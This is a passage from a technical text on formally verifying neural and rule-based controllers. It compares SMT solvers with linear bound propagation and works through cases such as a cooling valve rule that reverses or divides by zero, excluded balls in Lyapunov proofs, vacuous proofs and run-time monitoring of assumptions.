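The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind the envelope. The car example assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the brakes always deliver their full force, and the controller reads the true gap and speed and decides at least every τ seconds. If the car ahead brakes, the theorem no longer applies. A network can also fail the check and still be safe, because an envelope may forbid harmless actions. Where a proved envelope exists, checking the network against it still looks like the best use of a controller-only check, because the property comes from the physics rather than from an engineer's idea of reasonable behaviour.

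### Following the loop for a few seconds

Without an envelope or certificate, a tool can follow the loop forward in time. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes, step by step, a region that contains every state the loop could be in. The annual ARCH competition compares tools for this task. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 test problems, all with neural network controllers. Three of the problems give an idea of the scale:

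| System | State variables | Controller network | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | five layers of 20 units | keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | three hidden layers | keep every variable between −2 and 2 for 20 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | one hidden layer of 500 units | reach a target region within 10 s |

These proofs cover a short time and a small set of starting states. For the cart, each of the four variables starts in an interval of width 0.1. Together, these intervals make up about one part in 2.6 million of the box the cart has to stay in. Teuber and colleagues object that a cruise control's safety shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. However, the competition's cruise problem includes sudden braking, which their example rules out by assumption, so neither result implies the other.

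None of the four tools is an SMT solver. They enclose the reachable states in geometric shapes or polynomials with error bounds, and two of them bound the network with the linear method behind alpha-beta-CROWN. The competition's controllers read the state at intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds in the cruise problem, and hold their output in between. One tool, immrax, currently supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its proofs concern a different loop, without that delay. The valve example shows why this difference can matter.

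### SMT solvers against linear bounds

The clearest recent comparison concerns neural barrier functions. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified six of them, for systems with two to four state variables. They computed linear bounds on the barrier function, its slope and the physics, and split the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of boxes. They also gave the identically trained networks to dReal where they could:

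| Hidden layers (tanh units) | Time with linear bounds | Pieces examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

On the two networks that dReal finished, the new method was more than 300 times as fast, using a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Its running time can also rise steeply, as the last row shows. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and more than three million pieces on one system, but under two seconds on another.

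These networks are certificates, not controllers. A control barrier function proves that in every state of a region, some permitted action keeps the system inside. It doesn't prove that a particular learned controller picks such an action, so the engineer needs either a separate check or a filter that corrects the controller while it runs. Four of the six systems have no control input. The speed comparison is still informative for controllers, because a query with a neural controller in the loop contains the same components and usually one more network.

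Li and colleagues apply linear bounds to a wider range of control problems in their alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial. They combine the controller, the physics and the Lyapunov function V into one computation. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then bounds the change in V over a box of states. If it has to split the box, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

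The restriction to boxes complicates a Lyapunov argument, which needs the region where V ≤ β. Li and colleagues therefore verify that, at every point x in a surrounding box, either V(x) exceeds β or V falls in the next step. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would often reject a valid certificate. Their sample code also requires V to shrink by a tenth per step, with a tolerance of 0.000001. This proves convergence to a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which is enough for most machines.

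SMT solvers keep an advantage when the condition itself is complicated. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) studies how to make a system both stable and safe with limited control force. A Lyapunov function and a barrier function may each be valid and still require incompatible actions. For example, in some state, stability might require u < −0.5 while safety requires u > −0.2, so no action satisfies both.

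dReal can't directly check the property "for every state on the boundary, some action satisfies both" because it mixes "for every" with "some". Liu uses Farkas's lemma, the result behind proof certificates for linear constraints, to replace the unknown action with multipliers. In the example, adding the first inequality to twice the second cancels u and leaves the contradiction 0 < −0.6. dReal searches for a boundary state and non-negative multipliers that produce such a contradiction. If none exist, a suitable action is always available. The formula contains equations between the state and the multipliers, which an SMT solver accepts directly but a verifier built around boxes doesn't handle naturally. On Liu's two examples, the approach was less conservative than an established method based on polynomials. However, dReal may return spurious counterexamples near the equilibrium, so Liu has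 to treat that region separately.

Exact counterexamples are a weaker reason to use SMT solvers than they used to be. Z3's counterexamples to polynomial conditions are reliable training data for the next candidate, but dReal's are correct only to within its tolerance. Vertovec and colleagues also obtain genuine counterexamples from linear bounds by using the opposite bound on each term.

The choice therefore depends mainly on what the query contains. Z3 suits a short program combined with a polynomial model of a few state variables, while linear bounds are the better starting point for a neural certificate.

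## Counterexamples at degenerate and boundary inputs

With any solver, many counterexamples look useless at first, such as two equal limits, a temperature exactly on a threshold, or a pendulum already at rest. The property may fail at such a point yet hold throughout the operating range, meaning all the inputs the controller realistically receives in use. A degenerate input is one where a quantity the controller relies on becomes zero, equals another, or becomes undefined, as a ratio does when its denominator is zero. A boundary input lies on the edge of the declared range or on a switching threshold inside the controller.

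### Why solvers return extreme points

A claim about every input is false if it fails for a single one. The SMT query does not describe how often an input occurs, so an input that the controller will never read is as valid a counterexample as one it reads every second.

The simplex method also tends to find solutions on edges and corners, because it keeps many variables exactly at one of their limits while it adjusts the others. Training has a similar effect. It corrects the faults that appear in simulation, so those that remain are mostly at inputs the simulator rarely produces.

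Declared ranges make this worse because they are usually boxes, with a separate lower and upper limit for each input. When a box has many inputs, most of its volume is near the boundary. With 25 inputs, as in the video controller Pensieve, at least one input is in the top or bottom 5 percent of its range in 93 percent of the volume. A box also allows every combination of values. The cooling valve's setpoint S may be anywhere from 20 to 80 degrees and its temperature limit M anywhere from 70 to 90, so the limit is below the setpoint in one of every 24 combinations.

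### The cooling valve with equal or reversed limits

The valve follows u = 100 · clip((T − S)/(M − S), 0, 1), so cooling should begin at S and reach full strength at M. A two-copy query checks whether a higher temperature can ever close the valve. It can, for example with S = 80 and M = 70:

```
T = 75:   (75 − 80)/(70 − 80) = 0.5    u = 50
T = 90:   (90 − 80)/(70 − 80) = −1     u = 0
```

When M is below S, the rule is reversed, so the valve is fully open up to 70, closes as the machine warms from 70 to 80, and stays shut above 80. Python computes the same numbers as the solver, so this is a real violation of monotonicity, although it occurs only in a configuration nobody would choose on purpose.

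The case M = S is stranger. SMT-LIB, the standard that defines the common input language of SMT solvers, gives division a value for every pair of numbers but leaves the result of dividing by zero open. The solver may therefore use whatever result satisfies the query. With S = M = 75, it can set −1/0 to 1 and 1/0 to 0, which opens the valve fully at 74 degrees and shuts it at 76. Running code does something else:

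| T | Possible opening in the solver's answer | Array code (NumPy) | Plain Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 100 | 0 | exception |
| 75 | anything from 0 to 100 | NaN | exception |
| 76 | 0 | 100 | exception |

NumPy follows the floating-point rules, under which −1/0 is minus infinity and 1/0 is plus infinity. The clip turns these into 0 and 1, so the valve becomes an on-off switch at 75 degrees, and its response is monotone. At exactly 75 degrees, the quotient is 0/0, which is NaN, and the clip passes NaN to the valve.

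Unlike the monotonicity query, which reports a spurious fault when M = S, the output bound query misses a real one. The proof that u ≤ 100 relies only on the clip, so it also covers M = S. But when T = S = M, the code returns NaN or stops, so it doesn't produce a number of at most 100.

The result also depends on how the translator encodes the division. If it multiplies out the denominator, the quotient q must satisfy q·(M − S) = T − S. With S = M = 75 and T = 74, this becomes 0 = −1, which has no solution, so the encoding excludes that input without warning. With T = 75 it becomes 0 = 0, which any q satisfies. Each copy in a two-copy query has its own q, so if the query allows the two temperatures to be equal, the solver can return one temperature with two different valve openings. SMT-LIB division prevents this because dividing equal numerators by zero must give equal results.

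A separate query can check whether the controller has an output for every input. For the valve, the query is whether M − S can equal 0 within the declared range, and S = M = 75 satisfies it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) verifies a rule-based program that rates security risks from integer scores between 0 and 3. It checks that the program is defined for every input, separately from checking its output range and monotonicity.

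### Where such inputs come from

A controller that divides one measurement by another can encounter a zero denominator. Suppose a rule opens a valve to u = 30·Q/F percent, where Q is the heat load in kilowatts and F is the coolant flow in litres per second. With Q = 5, the rule gives 50 percent at F = 3 and 150,000 percent at F = 0.001. It is undefined at F = 0, when the pump is off. Excluding F = 0 stops the solver from choosing an arbitrary result there, but the controller would still produce very large outputs when F is close to zero.

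Limits can also coincide in a controller that does no division, such as one that clips fan speed between a minimum L and a maximum U, both entered by an operator. With L = U = 60, the fan runs at 60 percent at every temperature, so a query for a response to heat finds none. With L = 70 and U = 60, no speed u satisfies L ≤ u ≤ U, so every controller violates the bound.

Many systems mark a missing measurement with a sentinel value, a number that no real measurement could produce. Suppose −1 stands for a failed thermometer, and the program responds to it by opening the cooling valve fully. Raising the input T from −1 to 10 then lowers the opening from 100 to 0, and the solver reports a violation of monotonicity. The program's response is correct, but the property wrongly treats −1 as a temperature.

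Measurements can also be inconsistent with one another. A controller might read the present temperature, the temperature one minute ago and the rate of change per minute. The values 40, 90 and +5 may each be within range, but cooling from 90 to 40 in one minute is a rate of −50.

At a switching threshold, the result can depend on whether a comparison is strict. If the specification requires cooling from 60 degrees upwards and the code tests T > 60, the two disagree only at T = 60. Rounding also creates thresholds. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so round(2.5) is 2, but a translator that encodes rounding as the whole part of z + 0.5 gets 3. A query for a rounded value above 2, with z in [0, 2.5], then has z = 2.5 as its only solution, which the code doesn't reproduce. Other thresholds are part of the system's actual behaviour. In the steel-rolling simulator used by Siboni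 and colleagues, a height reduction below 1 mm leaves the slab unrolled, so the slab is rolled at a command of 1.0 mm but not at 0.9 mm.

The last source of counterexamples is a strict inequality required at a point where the two sides are equal. An engineer may require the valve to be open (u > 0) whenever T ≥ S. With S = 50 and M = 80, u is positive at every temperature above 50 but exactly 0 at T = 50, so T = 50 is a counterexample. Changing the condition to T > S removes it.

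Formulas can also miss failures at the limits of a number's range. Real numbers have no largest value, but a 16-bit counter in a control computer typically jumps from 32,767 to −32,768. *IRONPROOF* (2026), a tool that translates COBOL programs into Python and uses Z3 to check that the two agree, represents COBOL's fixed-length numbers as reals. The paper acknowledges that this misses overflow and truncation errors.

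### The excluded ball at an equilibrium

The degenerate input that researchers have studied most is the equilibrium, where the rate of change of a Lyapunov function is exactly zero. Take the unstable system dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −3x and V = x²/2:

```
dV/dt = x·(x + u) = x² − 3x² = −2x²
```

This is negative for every x except 0, so V is a valid Lyapunov function, but a delta-complete solver may fail to confirm it. The solver relaxes the negated condition, −2x² ≥ 0, to −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds for every x with |x| ≤ √(δ/2). With δ = 0.001, the solver can report a failure anywhere within 0.022 of the equilibrium, and making δ a hundred times smaller reduces this distance only tenfold. Adding x ≠ 0 to the query doesn't help, because the relaxation drops that condition.

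Interval arithmetic adds a second difficulty, because it bounds x² − 3x² from above by b² − 3a² when x ranges from a to b, with a > 0. This bound is negative only if b is less than about 1.73 times a, so the ranges have to shrink as they approach the equilibrium at 0. Five ranges cover the distance from 0.1 to 1, and 13 cover it from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number of ranges reaches 0.

The usual solution is to remove a small ball around the equilibrium from the query. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, search for a state that satisfies

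```
x1² + … + xn² ≥ ε    and    (V(x) ≤ 0  or  dV/dt ≥ 0)
```

The sum of squares is the squared distance from the equilibrium, so ε = 0.01 removes a ball of radius 0.1. They describe disturbances inside the ball as "physically insignificant" and choose δ much smaller than ε to reduce the number of spurious counterexamples. In the example, any δ below ε/3 rules them out. The solver also relaxes the ball condition, to x² ≥ ε − δ, which keeps x² above 2δ, but the relaxed conditions V ≤ δ and dV/dt ≥ −δ hold only where x² is at most 2δ. Spurious counterexamples don't invalidate the final proof, since the method only adds them to the training data, but they can waste a lot of time. Edwards and colleagues warn that their loop of training and checking may never end, even when the candidate is valid.

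How small the ball is varies widely. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, check a pendulum whose angle and angular speed both run from −π to π. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, check three systems, one of them the chaotic Lorenz system, and scale each variable to run from −1 to 1. They also calculate how large the ball may be for a separate argument to cover its inside:

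| Source | System | Excluded radius | Largest radius allowed | δ in dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | pendulum | 0.3 | not calculated | 0.001 |
| Hu and colleagues | Lorenz system | 0.1 | 0.8277 | 0.0001 |
| Hu and colleagues | magnetic levitation | 0.04 | 0.0617 | 0.0001 |
| Hu and colleagues | pendulum | 0.05 | 0.2118 | 0.00002 |

The radius of 0.3 removes only about 0.7 percent of the state space, but it corresponds to a lean of 17 degrees. For the pendulum of Hu and colleagues, a radius of 0.05 corresponds to 9 degrees. The excluded regions are small relative to the box, but either angle would be plainly visible on the machine.

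A proof outside the ball guarantees that the system enters the ball, but not that it stays there. In continuous time, the state may leave the ball again, but V can't rise above the lowest level that encloses the ball, provided the proof covers that level too. In discrete time, the state can jump, and *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) limits the jump with a constant L that describes how strongly the next state changes with the current state and control. With L = 2, a ball of radius 0.01 and a control that deviates by at most 0.03 inside the ball, the next state is at most 0.06 from the equilibrium. With a small enough ball and a region that the system can't leave, the proof therefore guarantees convergence as close to the equilibrium as desired, but not to the equilibrium itself.

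Excluding a ball around the origin can also hide a real fault. If training leaves a small offset in the controller, so that u = −3x + 0.02, the system settles at x = 0.01 instead of 0, and V rises everywhere between 0 and 0.01. A counterexample at x = 0.005 is genuine, but it lies among the spurious ones, and excluding a ball of radius 0.1 removes them all. Hu and colleagues avoid such an offset by subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium from its output everywhere, so the result at the equilibrium is exactly zero.

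They then close the gap inside the ball with a local argument. Near the equilibrium, the system behaves almost like a linear one, and its curvature only matters further out. Adding a term x² to the example gives dx/dt = x + x² + u. With u = −3x,

```
dV/dt = −2x² + x³ ≤ −(2 − |x|)·x²
```

so V falls for every x within 2 of the equilibrium, apart from the equilibrium itself. If the solver has covered everything outside 0.1, the two proofs overlap.

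For systems with several variables, Hu and colleagues proceed in the same way:

1. dReal proves that the neural Lyapunov function falls everywhere outside the ball.
2. A linear approximation of the loop at the equilibrium shows whether small disturbances die out. If they don't, the method rejects the controller.
3. An optimiser finds a quadratic function that falls along the linear approximation.
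4. A bound on the loop's curvature determines how far from the equilibrium this function still falls in the true, nonlinear model.
5. The ball has to fit inside a level set of the quadratic function that lies entirely within that distance. This gives the largest radius allowed.

All three systems pass, but the fourth step isn't a proof, because Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature by sampling many points in the ball and taking the largest value. The allowed radius is inversely proportional to the curvature bound, so the Lorenz result would still hold if the true bound were eight times the estimate, but the levitation result would fail if it were 55 percent higher. They also sample only inside the excluded ball but use the bound further out, to at least 0.8277 for the Lorenz system. Interval arithmetic over the larger region could fix both problems if the resulting radius is still large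 enough. It suits this task because bounding curvature doesn't require anything to be strictly negative. The argument also requires smooth functions near the equilibrium, which rules out a ReLU controller with a kink there.

Cutting out a ball also creates a new boundary. Hu and colleagues report that the solver tends to fail near the ball's surface, so they start 30 percent of their counterexample searches there during training.

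Barrier certificates have a similar problem because their condition on the rate of change applies only on the surface B(x) = 0, which is so thin that a random sample almost never hits it. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, found that this condition slowed the solver most. They check it last and, if the check times out, replace B(x) = 0 with |B(x)| < 0.05, which can produce false counterexamples. For example, if B(x) = x − 1 and dx/dt = 0.97 − x, the barrier is valid because B decreases at x = 1. But B increases at x = 0.96, so the solver can return that point as a counterexample to the relaxed condition.

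### Diagnosing a counterexample

An engineer should first run the counterexample through the actual code, using the deployed controller's libraries and number formats. The 2026 security framework does this by replaying its solver's counterexamples on the executable rules. For the valve, the code reproduces the closing at S = 80 and M = 70 but not at S = M = 75, so a replay distinguishes the two counterexamples.

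Rounding can change a counterexample during replay. A solver may return a temperature of 60 + 10^−20, which a computer rounds to exactly 60, moving it to the other side of a threshold. If u is the output at the lower temperature and v the output at the higher one, it is safer to require u ≤ v than to raise an alarm when v < u, because comparisons with NaN are false and the alarm would miss a NaN output.

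If the code confirms the violation, the next step is to find out whether the system can produce the input. For contradictory measurements, the engineer can add the missing relation to the query (for example, that the rate of change equals the difference between the two temperatures) and see whether any counterexample remains. For a configuration, someone has to check whether the program that accepts the settings rejects M ≤ S. Recorded data can show that an input occurs, but its absence from the data is much weaker evidence that it cannot, particularly if the data cover only normal operation.

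Moving the input slightly inward shows whether the solver has found an isolated point or the corner of a larger region. For the valve, the input has to be moved in both directions. If M rises from 75 to 75.01 while S stays at 75, the valve opens from 0 to 100 percent within a hundredth of a degree. This response is very steep but monotone. If M falls to 74.99, the valve closes completely within the same distance. The point M = S is therefore on the border of the region where the rule works backwards, and an engineer who tried only the first move would miss that region.

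The remaining task is to measure the region and the violation. Requesting more counterexamples from the solver is inefficient because each request needs another full search, and if the query excludes only the points already found, the next may lie right beside the last. Peruffo and colleagues instead scatter random points around a counterexample and follow the gradient from each towards larger violations. They use these points for training, but the same method can quickly survey the area around a counterexample. Adding a tolerance to the property then lets a solver prove an upper limit on the violation. For the valve, the violation reaches the full 100 percentage points and affects one in 24 combinations of settings.

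Sometimes a violation is small enough to be harmless. Wei and colleagues require V to fall at a rate of at least 0.1 times the squared distance from the equilibrium. If the controller misses this rate by at most 0.001 everywhere and the model is exact, V still falls at every distance above 0.1, because 0.1 · 0.1² = 0.001. The state then can't escape the region as long as the region's edge is more than 0.1 from the equilibrium.

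### Noise or an unhandled case

It is reasonable to treat many of these counterexamples as noise. A solver normally returns one counterexample per query, so a meaningless one can hide an important one. Each also takes time to investigate, and retraining a controller on impossible inputs may use some of its capacity on cases that never arise. Chang and colleagues are right that a tiny disturbance at an equilibrium has no practical importance, at least once someone has checked that the controller has no offset there.

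Counterexamples at degenerate inputs can matter even when those inputs are rare. A controller that runs once per second makes 31.5 million decisions a year, so an input with a one in ten million chance of occurring in any given second turns up about three times a year. Some degenerate inputs aren't rare. At every start-up, the coolant flow is zero and no earlier reading exists. A broken sensor can send its sentinel value for hours.

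S and M can be equal in practice, even though the points where they are equal have zero volume in the box. People type settings as whole numbers, and about one in 116 pairs of whole-degree settings in the declared ranges has S = M. People also prefer round numbers such as 70, 75 and 80, which probably makes a match more likely. Someone can reverse the limits simply by entering two numbers in the wrong order.

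Whether a counterexample at a degenerate or boundary input matters depends on whether anything in the system prevents that input and, if not, on what the code does with it. The valve's counterexample at S = M = 75 deserves attention, even though the reported violation is false, because in plain Python the division by zero stops the controller with an exception, perhaps while the machine is heating up.

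## Choosing the input range for a proof

An engineer can exclude degenerate inputs from a proof by narrowing the declared range. A proved property has the form

```
for every x:   if x satisfies the range constraints,
               then the property holds at x
```

The theorem assumes that inputs lie within the chosen range, so it does not cover inputs outside it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls such evidence conditional for this reason. For example, Siboni and colleagues' declared range for the steel-rolling programs let the limit on height reduction go up to 50 mm, and some of the programs stopped with an exception at a limit of 60 mm. A proof over a wide range also holds over every part of it, so narrowing the range makes a property easier to prove but weakens the theorem.

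### What supports each limit

Limits taken from the hardware are the best supported. If a thermometer's converter can only output values from 10 to 100 degrees, no other reading reaches the controller, whatever the machine does. But such ranges are wide and include special codes. Siboni and colleagues let the rolling force range from −100 to 4 million newtons because their simulator reports −100 before the first pass. That range also includes values such as −37, which is neither a real force nor a code. The constraint "force = −100 or force ≥ 0" excludes these values and adds only one case for the solver.

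Logged data give narrower limits with weaker justification. If an engineer uses the highest temperature of the past year as the upper limit and nothing about the plant changes, the temperature has an even chance of exceeding that limit in the coming year, because either year is equally likely to have the higher peak. A new controller makes the log even less relevant, because it may steer the plant into states that the old one avoided.

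Constraints that relate inputs to each other exclude impossible combinations that separate limits allow. For steel rolling, Siboni and colleagues set separate ranges for a slab's thickness and its target thickness. Together these ranges include slabs 10 mm thinner than their target, a case that their random tests exclude. Definitions and physical laws are good sources of such relations, but real measurements satisfy them only approximately. For example, a controller might read a temperature P, a temperature T one minute later, and the rate of change R. The true values satisfy R = T − P, but almost no set of noisy readings does, so a proof that assumes this equation covers almost none of the inputs the code receives. If each reading can be off by up to 0.2 degrees, the constraint should be |R − (T − P)| ≤ 0.6.

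A proved invariant of the closed loop can also justify a narrow range. With a setpoint of 50 and a limit of 80, the cooling valve without delay keeps a machine that starts between 50 and 60 degrees at or below 70, so properties of that controller need checking only up to 70. The proof applies only to that controller and model, and a delay in the readings can break the invariant. The reasoning can also become circular if the proof of the invariant relies on the property and the property is checked only inside the invariant. The two then have to be proved together, one step at a time, as in the VerSAILLE method.

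### Four responses on the cooling valve

The valve rule u = 100 · clip((T − S)/(M − S), 0, 1) works backwards when the temperature limit M is below the setpoint S, and it divides by zero when they are equal. An engineer can add a constraint, repair the rule, accept a tolerance or guard the input while the controller runs.

Adding the constraint M − S ≥ 5 makes the response to T provably monotone. Let q1 and q2 be the quotients at two temperatures T1 ≤ T2. Then

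```
(q2 − q1)·(M − S) = T2 − T1 ≥ 0
```

and because M − S is positive, q2 is at least q1. The clip preserves that order. M − S > 0 would be enough for this argument, but the margin of 5 also limits the response to 20 percentage points per degree, and it survives the relaxation in a delta-complete solver.

The constraint excludes 9.4 percent of the combinations of S and M in the declared range, and the code still misbehaves for those combinations. Some other part of the system has to reject them at all times, including while an operator is changing the settings. For example, an operator who raises S from 50 to 80 and then M from 70 to 90 creates the excluded combination S = 80 and M = 70 between the two changes, unless the program applies both values together.

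One repair replaces the denominator with max(M − S, 5). Another keeps M and moves the start of cooling down to min(S, M − 5). Both make the response monotone over the whole declared range, as does a guard that opens the valve fully when M − S is below 5. With S = 80 and M = 70, the four versions open the valve by these percentages:

| Temperature | Original rule | Denominator at least 5 | Start moved down | Guard |
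|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first repair keeps the valve closed up to 80 degrees on a machine whose limit is 70. The monotonicity proof can't reveal this, but a query for the property "u = 100 whenever T ≥ M" would. Moving the start satisfies both properties but silently overrides the operator's setpoint.

A tolerance would not help here because the original rule can close the valve by the full 100 percentage points. Only a tolerance of 100 would pass, and the output bound already guarantees that the valve never closes by more than that. Tolerances suit small violations, such as the drop of 0.1 in the network with the 1.1 weight. A tolerance added because of one odd input also permits equally large drops at ordinary temperatures, unless the engineer confines it to inputs near the odd one.

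The guard tests the assumption before each use of the rule:

```
if M − S >= 5:   use the valve rule
else:            open the valve fully and raise an alarm
```

Written this way, the test also sends a NaN setting to the fallback, whereas "if M − S < 5" would send it to the rule. The test does not protect a machine that must not run cold, for which full cooling may be the wrong fallback.

Repairing a short program usually seems best, because the proof then doesn't depend on a settings screen that someone else maintains. A guard makes more sense for a large network that nobody can edit by hand.

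### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

Constraints can also exclude too many inputs. Suppose the valve query requires M − S ≥ 5, and for a hotter machine someone changes the range of S to [86, 95] but leaves M in [70, 90]. The difference is now at most 4, so no input satisfies the constraints. Z3 then returns "unsatisfiable" for every property, so it vacuously proves both u ≤ 100 and u ≥ 200.

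Consistent constraints can also make a proof uninformative. If someone types T ≤ S instead of S ≤ M, some inputs still satisfy the constraints, but the valve is shut at all of them, so its response is trivially monotone.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a realistic model. The paper uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X instead of an SMT solver, but the errors are in the assumptions and could occur with either. In the model, a driving program, treated as a black box, requests an acceleration, and a safety controller overrides the request and brakes when necessary. The car must stop before any stationary obstacle. The model assumes that an obstacle is never closer than the car's braking distance, which seems reasonable because no controller could otherwise stop in time.

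The faulty safety controller checks only that the car can't reach the obstacle before the next decision, and it ignores the car's speed at that point. In the paper's example, the car is stationary 1 metre from the obstacle, decisions are 1 second apart, and the maximum acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The controller permits 1.8. One second later, the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop at the assumed deceleration of 3 metres per second squared.

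The proof still succeeds because the model applies its assumption again at every step. An obstacle 0.1 metres away now violates that assumption, so the model excludes the case where the obstacle stays in place and keeps only those where it has moved far enough away. Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the obstacle can stay where it is in every state the invariant allows. The proof then fails for the faulty controller but succeeds for a corrected one that adds the braking distance needed after accelerating. In the example, the corrected controller would require a distance of 1.67 metres before letting the car accelerate.

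In another version of the model, the assumptions rule out a collision whatever the safety controller does. The driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one period, and the obstacle is at least that far away. The car also starts at a standstill, where its braking distance is zero, so under these assumptions it can never move.

### Testing the assumptions before trusting the proof

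The easiest check is to run the query without the negated property. If the constraints and the controller alone are unsatisfiable, the proof is vacuous. This catches the contradictory ranges of S and M but not the parked car, because a stationary car is a valid solution. For the valve, a stricter query searches for an allowed input that opens it halfway. The mistaken constraint T ≤ S fails this test.

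Selvaraj and colleagues remove the controller and try the proof again. If it still succeeds, the original proof did not depend on the controller. The equivalent in an SMT query is to run the free-variable test for imposed bounds with any final clip also removed. If the constraints apply only to the inputs, the proof of an output bound should then fail immediately. If they also apply to the machine's next state, as in the car model, the proof may still succeed, which means that the assumptions alone guarantee safety.

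Planting a known fault tests the whole set-up, including the translation. Siboni and colleagues' query for a monotone response in the steel-rolling programs compared a fixed formula with itself instead of comparing two runs of the controller, so Z3 "proved" the property for all 174 programs. With the corrected query, it proved the property for 98. A program with a deliberately reversed response would have exposed the mistake, much as a planted rule did for the fuzzy pendulum controller. The fault has to be in the part of the input range whose coverage is in doubt, because detecting a reversal at 20 degrees doesn't show that the query covers 75 degrees.

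### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

An assumption that was true at design time may fail later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats both run-time monitors and proved properties as products of verification. For the valve, the guard serves as the monitor by comparing two known numbers. Assumptions about noise, friction or a vehicle's true position are harder to monitor because no sensor measures them directly.

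Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each assumption holds. The assumptions concern the starting state, the equations of motion and how measurements relate to the true state. If safety requires two assumptions to hold together, one option is to multiply their estimates, which gives the exact probability that both hold if the assumptions are independent and the estimates are correct.

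They tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, both with neural network controllers. Given one case that ended safely and one that didn't, a useful monitor should assign the safe case the higher confidence. For the car, the two monitors did so 70 and 67 percent of the time, and the product of their confidences did so 78 percent of the time. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 80, 66 and 82 percent. In its worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. These monitors can give a useful warning, but they don't restore the certainty of the proof once its assumptions are in doubt.

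Very narrow assumptions also make poor monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example that if a proof assumes no measurement noise, a monitor checking that assumption would almost always sound the alarm. For ranges taken from logged or training data, *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) suggests measuring how far the current input lies from the training inputs. That can reveal an unfamiliar combination of values even when each value is within its own limits, but a large distance doesn't mean the controller is wrong for that input.

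The monitor's alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work, whatever the monitor measures. In the first car model, the alarm would come after the car had accelerated, too late for braking to prevent the collision. Selvaraj and colleagues instead expect needless braking for the model with the overly strong assumption.

### Letting the verifier trim the region

The verifier can also find the range itself. Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible starting states and model parameters into boxes, verify each box separately and use the union of the boxes that pass as their assumption. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the region during a single verification run.

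One method uses a Lyapunov function V and two levels, c1 < c2, and requires V to decrease wherever its value lies between them. The verifier splits the state space into boxes and searches the least promising one for a counterexample. If it finds one, it takes whichever level is closer to the value of V at that point and moves it just past that value, raising c1 or lowering c2. Each change only shrinks the set of states the claim covers, so boxes already verified stay verified. Earlier methods restarted the verification for every new pair of levels.

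Take a closed loop with dx/dt = x³ − x and V = x². V falls when x is between −1 and 1, except at 0. Let the levels start at 0.01 and 1.44, with a margin of 0.01:

1. A counterexample at x = 1.1 has V = 1.21, so c2 drops to 1.20.
2. Another at x = 1.05 has V = 1.1025, so c2 drops to 1.0925.
3. At x = 1, V stays constant instead of falling, so c2 drops to 0.99.

No counterexample remains, and the certified region extends from about −0.995 to 0.995. A trajectory that starts there enters the small region V ≤ 0.01 and can't leave it. For a system in a bounded box, Li and colleagues also require the state to move inwards wherever the certified region touches the edge of the box.

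On six two-dimensional test cases, the paper's version of alpha-beta-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds each, while dReal took between 114 and 39,265 seconds. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of trimming from that of the faster verifier. On the cart-pole, alpha-beta-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no result. For a six-dimensional quadrotor, a 58-hour run proved only that the state can't leave one region, because the verified band of V was just 0.00001 wide.

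The paper's method also enlarges the box used for training. It simulates trajectories and extends the box to the farthest states visited by those that converge. For the cart-pole, the final certified region had about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one. The paper's largest gain, more than 150,000-fold for the quadrotor, is supported only by a search that found no counterexamples, which is not a proof.

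Trimming shows where the controller works, so the engineer still has to compare the trimmed range with the operating range. If the machine in the small example can start at x = 1.2, the proof is correct but doesn't cover that starting point.

### Repairing the controller from a failed proof

If the input range can't be narrowed, the controller has to change. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that automates this change. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The paper's example controllers are trained by gradient descent but can be written exactly as digital circuits, so a repair can change one cell without affecting the others.

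The method uses reachability analysis and a constraint solver instead of an SMT solver:

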